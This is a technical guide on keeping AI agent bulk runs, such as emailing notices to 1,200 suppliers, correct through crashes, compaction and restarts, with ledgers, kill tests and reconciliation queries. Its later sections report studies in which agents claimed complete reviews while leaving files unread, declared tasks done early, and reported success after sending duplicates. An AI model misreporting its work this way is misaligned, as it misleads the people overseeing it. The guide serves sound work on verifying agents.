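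If an agent checks too early whether an item is done, two workers can still process it. Nylas recommends that an agent lock an email thread for 30 seconds, check whether someone has already replied, and then write and send its reply. If the model takes 40 seconds to write, the lock expires, a second worker finds no reply, and both send one. Checking after the reply is written, just before sending it, avoids most of these duplicates.

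A worker with a long task can also renew its claim while it works. *HearthNet* (2026), which describes a group of smart-home agents, uses regular signals called heartbeats and treats a managing agent as unresponsive after it misses two. If that agent returns with an expired permission, a central agent rejects its commands until it has loaded the current state and obtained a new permission. This works because every command passes through the central agent. In a supplier run, a mail tool with sole access to the mail password could play this role.

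### Limits on attempts

Some items will never succeed. Suppose the program crashes whenever it opens supplier 845's contract because the file is damaged. If each restart returns the stale claim to "pending", supplier 845 is again first on the list, and the program crashes again before reaching the 355 suppliers after it.

A limit of three attempts solves this only if the program counts each attempt before starting it. If it counts afterwards, it will crash each time before updating the count, which will stay at zero. In the example above, the write that claims a supplier therefore also adds one to its number of attempts. After the third crash, the restarted program marks supplier 845 as "failed", provided it can confirm that no notice went out, and continues with 846.

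The right limit depends on the cause of the failure. *Wactorz* (2026), a system of agents that write their own code, keeps restarting an agent after repeated crashes but lengthens the delay, eventually to an hour. It does this because outages usually end, while an agent that has been switched off stays off until someone notices. But if an agent's code doesn't compile, Wactorz reports the error to the user and doesn't restart the agent, since waiting won't repair the code. In the supplier run, the agent should wait longer if the mail service is overloaded, but it needs a new address if one is rejected.

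An outage shouldn't use up every item's attempts. If the mail service is down and rejects each request within two seconds, a program that reuses saved texts could exhaust three attempts for all 572 pending suppliers in 57 minutes. The program should stop after several identical failures in a row and resume later without counting those attempts. It should also move failed suppliers to the end of the list so that they don't hold up the others.

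Nylas also recommends a limit on successful actions. If an agent has already sent three messages in a thread within five minutes, the next one goes to a person instead. This catches errors that an attempt limit misses, since each message counts as a success. For the supplier run, the natural limit is one notice per supplier unless a person approves another.

An item that reaches its limit keeps its row and its recorded reason, and it still counts in the totals. The run may end with three failed suppliers, but its final message has to list them, and someone has to decide what happens to each. Nylas likewise advises logging every message the agent skips, because silent skips are hard to investigate later.

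### Making the agent consult the ledger

A surrounding program's code reads the ledger on every pass. An agent that chooses its own steps has to be made to read it, and after compaction the agent may not know that there is any reason to do so.

| Trigger | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A routine at the start of each session | Crashes and context resets | Compaction in the middle of a session |
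| A hook after compaction | Compaction | Harnesses without such a hook, and hooks that fail silently |
| A rule to query the ledger before every batch | Every kind of interruption | Batches in which the model doesn't follow the rule |

The script that launches the agent should run the restart procedure and put the totals for each state, the items in doubt and the next 25 suppliers in the agent's first message. The agent then has this information before it makes its first decision, and the restart doesn't depend on the agent looking it up.

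A hook is a script that the harness runs when a particular event occurs. After compaction, it can insert the same few lines into the conversation, along with any standing rules that might be missing from the summary, such as excluding suppliers in a legal dispute. The user should test the hook by triggering compaction on purpose, because the agent can't tell a hook that produces no output from no hook at all.

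Unlike the other two triggers and the Codex user's workaround, the rule to query before every batch doesn't depend on detecting an interruption, but the model still has to follow it.

A tool named `next_batch` can remove that weakness if it is the agent's only way to get supplier numbers, because the agent then can't begin a batch without querying the ledger. Compaction in the middle of a batch remains a problem, because the agent might start the same 25 suppliers again and repeat up to 24 of them. Handing out one supplier at a time reduces the number of possible repeats, and a mail tool that checks the supplier's ledger row before sending prevents the rest.

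### HSC-Bench and whether agents follow the record

An agent may read the ledger and still not act on it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one model continues another's unfinished work. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench (October 2026), has 1,039 tasks. In 300 of them, the receiving model has to find the code relevant to a software problem. The other 739 are synthetic tasks in which it has to respect earlier decisions, completed operations or reported progress.

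Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2, took over the same histories. Each received either the most recent part of the conversation or an equally long structured state listing facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. GPT-4.1 wrote the structured state, so the state was closer to a good progress file than to a ledger kept by a program.

Structured state helped all six models to find relevant code, especially when the file names no longer appeared in the recent conversation. In the other tasks, it raised the share that met every requirement by 7 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5.4 was also tested with other forms of the record:

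| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 42.8% |
| Recent conversation | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

The gap between the last two rows is the most relevant to a bulk run. The model did much better when it was given the current state directly, as a ledger query would do, than when it had to work out that state from the full history. However, the state it was given also revealed the targets used for grading, so an ordinary ledger would probably help less.

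Despite the 7 to 12 point advantage, it is less certain that structured state helps in general. When Li and colleagues also checked whether one more field gave the correct order status, only GPT-5.4 still did better with structured state. The other five models did worse with it, although for four of them the difference could be due to chance.

A smaller comparison tested whether models repeat a completed action. In 19 tasks, an earlier agent had already updated the address on an order, and both the structured state and the recent conversation showed this. Six models continued each task from each form of the record, giving 114 continuations per form. With the structured state, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus each repeated the update once, on the same task. No model repeated it with the recent conversation.

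These two cases show that a model can receive a clear record of a completed action and still repeat it. They don't show that structured state makes this more likely, because if the form of the record made no difference, both repeats would still fall on the structured side one time in four. They also can't establish a rate, since a single odd task produced both repeats. Even if the 114 continuations were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%.

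The full set of order tasks is a larger sample, but it includes cases where the record was less explicit. Models repeated a completed update in 18 of 2,316 continuations with structured state and in 12 of 2,316 with the recent conversation. A gap of that size would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Models correctly reported what was complete more often with structured state (87.3%, compared with 77.3%), but kept to the permitted number of updates about as often.

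Each HSC-Bench task has just one handoff, while the supplier run has a crash, a compaction and a context reset. The repeats are rare enough that a user might never see one in a short trial, but a rate below 1% could still mean several duplicates in a run of 1,170 notices.

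## Testing and checking a run that was interrupted

A short trial is more likely to expose lost or repeated items if the tester interrupts it on purpose. Twenty suppliers are enough if they include awkward cases: an invalid address, an excluded supplier, two subsidiaries that share a mailbox, and a contract that exists only as a scan. The notices go to a dummy mail service that accepts requests like the real one but delivers nothing.

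### Killing the process at three points

The dummy service adds one line to its own log for each request it accepts. In Khan's kill tests, which used this setup, the log entry was itself the effect he counted, so a crash could not occur between the effect and the count. The log must be separate from the ledger because the test compares the two.

The tester first runs the list without interruption and keeps the result. The model words its notices differently each time, so later comparisons cover the state of each row and the number of messages per supplier, but not the text. The tester then repeats the run and kills the process at supplier 8, at one of three points:

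```
    ledger.set(supplier.id, "in doubt", draft, key, now())
    barrier("before the action")
    receipt = mail.send(supplier.email, draft, key)
    barrier("between action and entry")
    ledger.set(supplier.id, "done", receipt.message_id)
    barrier("after the entry")
```

In normal use, `barrier` does nothing. In a test, the chosen `barrier` creates a marker file and waits, and a second script kills the process when the file appears. Khan also used a file as the signal, because a kill after a fixed number of seconds could happen at any point in the run. The operating system should force the kill, because if the program raises an error instead, its clean-up code may still save data that would be lost in a real crash.

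| Point of the kill | Ledger after the kill | Messages after the kill | Messages after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | In doubt | 0 | 1 |
| Between action and entry | In doubt | 1 | 1 |
| After the entry | Done | 1 | 1 |

When Khan killed a workflow at three such points, his log had zero, one and one entries, respectively, and only the middle kill led to a second entry after the restart. A system with neither keys nor a read-back is expected to behave this way. But in the test described earlier, LangGraph repeated a task whose result it had already saved, so the third kill is worth testing too. If an item needs several actions, the tester should add a barrier after each action and each entry.

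Differences from the uninterrupted run usually point to a particular fault:

| Difference | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Supplier 8 gets no message | The restart treats "in doubt" as "done" |
| Supplier 8 gets two messages after the middle kill | The retry uses a new key, or the program doesn't look before retrying |
| Supplier 8 gets two messages after the last kill | The entry was still in the program's memory, or the restart follows a framework's checkpoint instead of the ledger |
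| Suppliers 1 to 7 get two messages each | The restart created a new ledger |
| The messages are right, but supplier 8 stays in doubt | Nothing in the restart procedure settles items in doubt |
| The excluded supplier gets a message | The exclusion was only in the conversation |

Killing a process doesn't simulate a power cut. Switching off a virtual machine in the middle of a run is a closer test.

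The dummy service should also imitate late commits. Li's LIMBO is a good model because its timeout message is identical whether or not the action took effect. Its simulated clock lets an agent "wait" two hours in a moment. The grader counts actions only after any requests still in transit when the agent stopped have taken effect. A tester who counted sooner would miss duplicates created by those requests.

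To test that runs cannot overlap, the tester starts a second copy while the first is waiting at a barrier. The second copy should exit without processing any items. Launching two copies at once is a weaker test because it may pass only through lucky timing.

If a program runs the loop, the tester can replace the model's responses with fixed text, and killing the run once at each point is usually enough. An agent that chooses its own steps may restart correctly nine times and fail the tenth. To be 95% confident that it repeats an item in fewer than 1% of restarts, a tester would need 299 independent restarts without a repeat. It takes far less work to test a mail tool that blocks a second send for the same item.

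### Forcing a compaction or a reset

Processing twenty suppliers uses only about 60,000 tokens, so the tester has to lower the harness's compaction threshold or trigger compaction by hand, preferably in the middle of a batch. To test a context reset, the tester closes the session and starts a new one from the saved files.

A useful test is to continue several times from the same compaction. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026), a study of 590 compactions in AppWorld, describes an agent that had been reading pages of payment requests. All five continuations from its summary began by requesting page 2. Four then hit an error because the summary described program variables that no longer existed, and they requested page 0 again. The researchers chose this case for clarity, and its effect was five times the average.

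In the supplier run, a summary might likewise mention a variable that holds the remaining suppliers. If that variable is gone, the agent may load the full list and start again at supplier 1. The test then shows whether the mail tool blocks the repeat emails.

Repeated lookups are harder to interpret than repeated emails. According to *Same Context, Different Agents*, agents that tended to stop early mostly repeated actions to recover something compaction had dropped. Only 14% of their repeats rechecked a result they still had, compared with 81% for agents that tended to answer too soon. The tester should read the summary before blaming it for a repeated lookup. If the summary needs fixing, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends changing one element of the compaction policy at a time and comparing runs on the same task.

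A further test is to resume without any summary. Chen and colleagues did this with the programming tasks in CompAct-Bench:

| Point of the interruption | Solved from the files alone | Solved with a summary as well |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| One half | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The summary made little difference early on but helped later, probably because it recorded decisions and rejected approaches that the files didn't show. In a supplier run, the manifest, the ledger and the written instructions should be enough without a summary. If the agent does worse without one, the summary contains something that belongs in one of those files.

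### Why published benchmarks can't replace these tests

No published benchmark appears to force context resets while an agent works through a list of hundreds of items, although a search limited to research preprints could have missed one. Some benchmarks interrupt the agent but don't use long lists. CompAct-Bench compacts each task's history once, and the HSC-Bench tasks from Li and colleagues each have a single handoff. *Handoff Debt* (2026) has one coding agent take over from another and measures the extra steps and tokens the second one needs. Those extra steps and tokens matter in programming, but sending a duplicate email would add few of them.

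Other benchmarks give the agent too much to read. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents as their context grows. In one example, an agent that had to find every matching product in a catalogue fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, as if it had seen them all. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes tests that supply several times more input than the agent's window can hold. But these tests give no credit for answers that exist only in files, so even a perfect ledger on disk would not raise the score.

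The study closest to office work is *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), which had an agent break expenses down into individual entries. The agent completed 71.0% with its full history, 79.0% when the harness removed older tool results, and 91.6% when the harness also added a summary. These scores measure how much of each expense the agent broke down, not whether it entered anything twice.

### Comparing the ledger with the mail log by ID

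A run can still go wrong after passing its tests, and a run without the usual safeguards probably will. Suppose the company has to notify 1,200 suppliers again a year later, in a run called terms-2027. This time an agent sends the notices with its own scripts, nothing stops a second process from starting, and the ledger accepts "done" without a message ID.

When no suppliers are pending, the ledger shows 1,171 done, 14 failed, 9 skipped and 6 in doubt. The total of 1,200 shows only that every supplier has a row. The mail service's log contains 1,176 messages to 1,173 different suppliers.

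The log therefore has five more messages than the ledger has finished suppliers. This difference combines three kinds of error, so it is wrong to explain it by assuming that five of the six suppliers in doubt had their notices sent and one didn't.

| What happened | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|
| Three suppliers in doubt had received the notice | +3 |
| Three suppliers received it twice | +3 |
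| One supplier marked "done" never received it | −1 |
| Total | +5 |

Counting distinct suppliers instead of messages removes the duplicates but still hides the missing notice. The difference is then two, the same as if two of the suppliers in doubt had received their notices.

To find the errors, a program has to match individual suppliers. Each notice has the run's name and the supplier number in its subject line, so the program can load this run's messages into a table called `mail_log` and run four queries:

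```
-- 1. Marked done, but no message
SELECT id FROM ledger WHERE state = 'done'
EXCEPT SELECT supplier_id FROM mail_log;

-- 2. Message sent, but not marked done
SELECT id, state FROM ledger WHERE state <> 'done'
AND id IN (SELECT supplier_id FROM mail_log);

-- 3. Message to a supplier not in the ledger
SELECT supplier_id FROM mail_log
EXCEPT SELECT id FROM ledger;

-- 4. More than one message
SELECT supplier_id, COUNT(*) FROM mail_log
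GROUP BY supplier_id HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

| Query | Result | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S-0431 | A script printed "sent", but the system killed it before it reached the mail service | Send the notice |
| 2 | S-1003, S-1005, S-1006, all in doubt | The mail service accepted the messages but its replies never arrived | Mark them "done" and store the message IDs |
| 3 | None | | |
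| 4 | S-0196 | Late commit: the first request took effect after the agent had sent a second | Record the duplicate |
| 4 | S-0804, S-0805 | Someone restarted the run while the old process was still sending | Record the duplicates |

The second query would also show a notice sent to an excluded supplier, listed with the state "skipped". The third would find messages with a missing or mistyped supplier number.

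After these corrections, 1,173 suppliers are done and one is pending. Once the agent sends the missing notice, the ledger shows 1,174 done, 14 failed, 9 skipped and 3 in doubt. The log has 1,177 messages, one for each supplier marked done plus the three duplicates.

The comparison works only if the program has the whole log, so paging needs the same care here as it did for the manifest. The program should also repeat the comparison the next day, in case another late message has gone out. If the rows contain message IDs, it should check that each ID belongs to a message sent to the supplier in that row, because an agent could have copied the ID from another row. For a task that produces files, the program can compare the ledger with the file names in the same way.

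### Taking samples around every interruption

The queries check that a message exists, but not that its contents are right. A person has to read some of the notices and compare them with the contracts. Choosing those notices purely at random would be inefficient. If nobody had run the queries, a random sample of 50 of the 1,171 rows marked "done" would have had only a 4% chance of including S-0431.

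The terms-2027 run had five interruptions: a timeout, a killed command, a compaction, a crash and an outage of the mail service. Checking the five rows changed just before each interruption and the five changed just after it also means reading 50 rows. These would include S-0431 and all three duplicates. The rows should be ordered by the time of their last change, because the agent may have retried an early supplier much later.

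This example is invented, but there is some evidence that errors concentrate this way. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) counted repeated readings by agents in nine programming runs, each with at least one compaction. In 24 of the 61 repeated readings, a compaction fell between the earlier reading and the repeat. Three runs accounted for 21 of those 24, and four runs had no repeated readings.

Resuming without errors after one interruption is weak evidence that a run will do so after the next, so the user should check a sample of items around every interruption. More than half of the repeated readings had no compaction between the first reading and the second, so it is worth also checking a few random rows from stretches without interruptions. This evidence comes from only nine runs, and rereading a file is much less serious than sending an email twice.

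After a compaction, the reviewer should compare the first few notices written after it with the last few written before it. If the summary dropped an instruction, such as including the phone number for questions, every later notice may lack that number. Finding one notice with such an omission is reason enough to check all the notices written since the compaction.

### Checking before the agent may finish

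The agent shouldn't be able to end the run until a program has made these comparisons. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an agent for desktop software that treats its own claim to be done as only a proposal. In one task, the agent had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. It claimed to be done when 8 were complete. A separate check of the required cells rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 contained a city.

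An agent without this check looked up some cities correctly but left many cells blank, pasted a search query into one of them, and ran out of steps before finishing. This is a single example, and counting the filled cells doesn't show that the cities are right.

Wu and colleagues also tested their verifier on the final "done" decision in 354 runs with one model. It accepted 81% of the runs that had succeeded, compared with 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. But their published scores imply that nearly three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. In an audit of 83 failed runs, the most common problem was faulty checking, such as accepting weak evidence or overlooking that a later action had undone earlier work.

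The supplier run can be checked more reliably, because code can compare supplier numbers exactly and no model has to judge a screen. The check must use the original manifest. *Do Not Restart* (2026), which studies agents that take over unfinished work, notes that omissions are hard to detect if the new agent defines its own target. An agent that had lost 200 suppliers from its list could complete the other 1,000 and pass a check against that list.

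The check should allow the run to end with some suppliers failed or in doubt, as long as each of these has a recorded reason. If it required 1,200 successes, the agent could finish only by making unsafe retries or writing false entries.

### What the final report should contain

A program should fill in the final report from the ledger, because agents' own accounts are unreliable even when a run isn't interrupted. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted within their context windows (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files.

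Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so a confident report is little help in judging how much is missing. Instructing agents to delegate parts of the review made complete coverage more common. But across six models, agents didn't disclose that their review was incomplete in 83% to 100% of the cases where it still was.

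Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates may be lower elsewhere. But the agents in LIMBO also usually reported success after causing a duplicate. For the terms-2027 run, the report could look like this:

```
Run terms-2027: 1,200 suppliers, 09:00 to 16:10
Done 1,174 | Failed 14 | Skipped 9 | In doubt 3 | Pending 0
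Mail log: 1,177 messages to 1,174 suppliers

In doubt, no message found: S-1004, S-1007, S-1008
Received two notices: S-0196, S-0804, S-0805

Interruptions
10:05  Call timed out at S-0196
11:24  Command killed at S-0431; notice sent after the final check
12:40  Compaction after S-0660
13:28  Crash at S-0803; restarted while old process was running
14:35  Mail service stopped responding, S-1003 to S-1008

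Ledger: /runs/terms-2027/ledger.db
Failed and skipped suppliers, with reasons: /runs/terms-2027/open.csv
```

The user needs the list of interruptions to know where to sample, and the path to the ledger to look up any supplier who complains. The three suppliers in doubt belong near the top, because the user has to decide whether to risk sending them a second notice. The agent can add an explanation, such as that 11 of the 14 failures came from one outdated address file, but it shouldn't be able to change the numbers.
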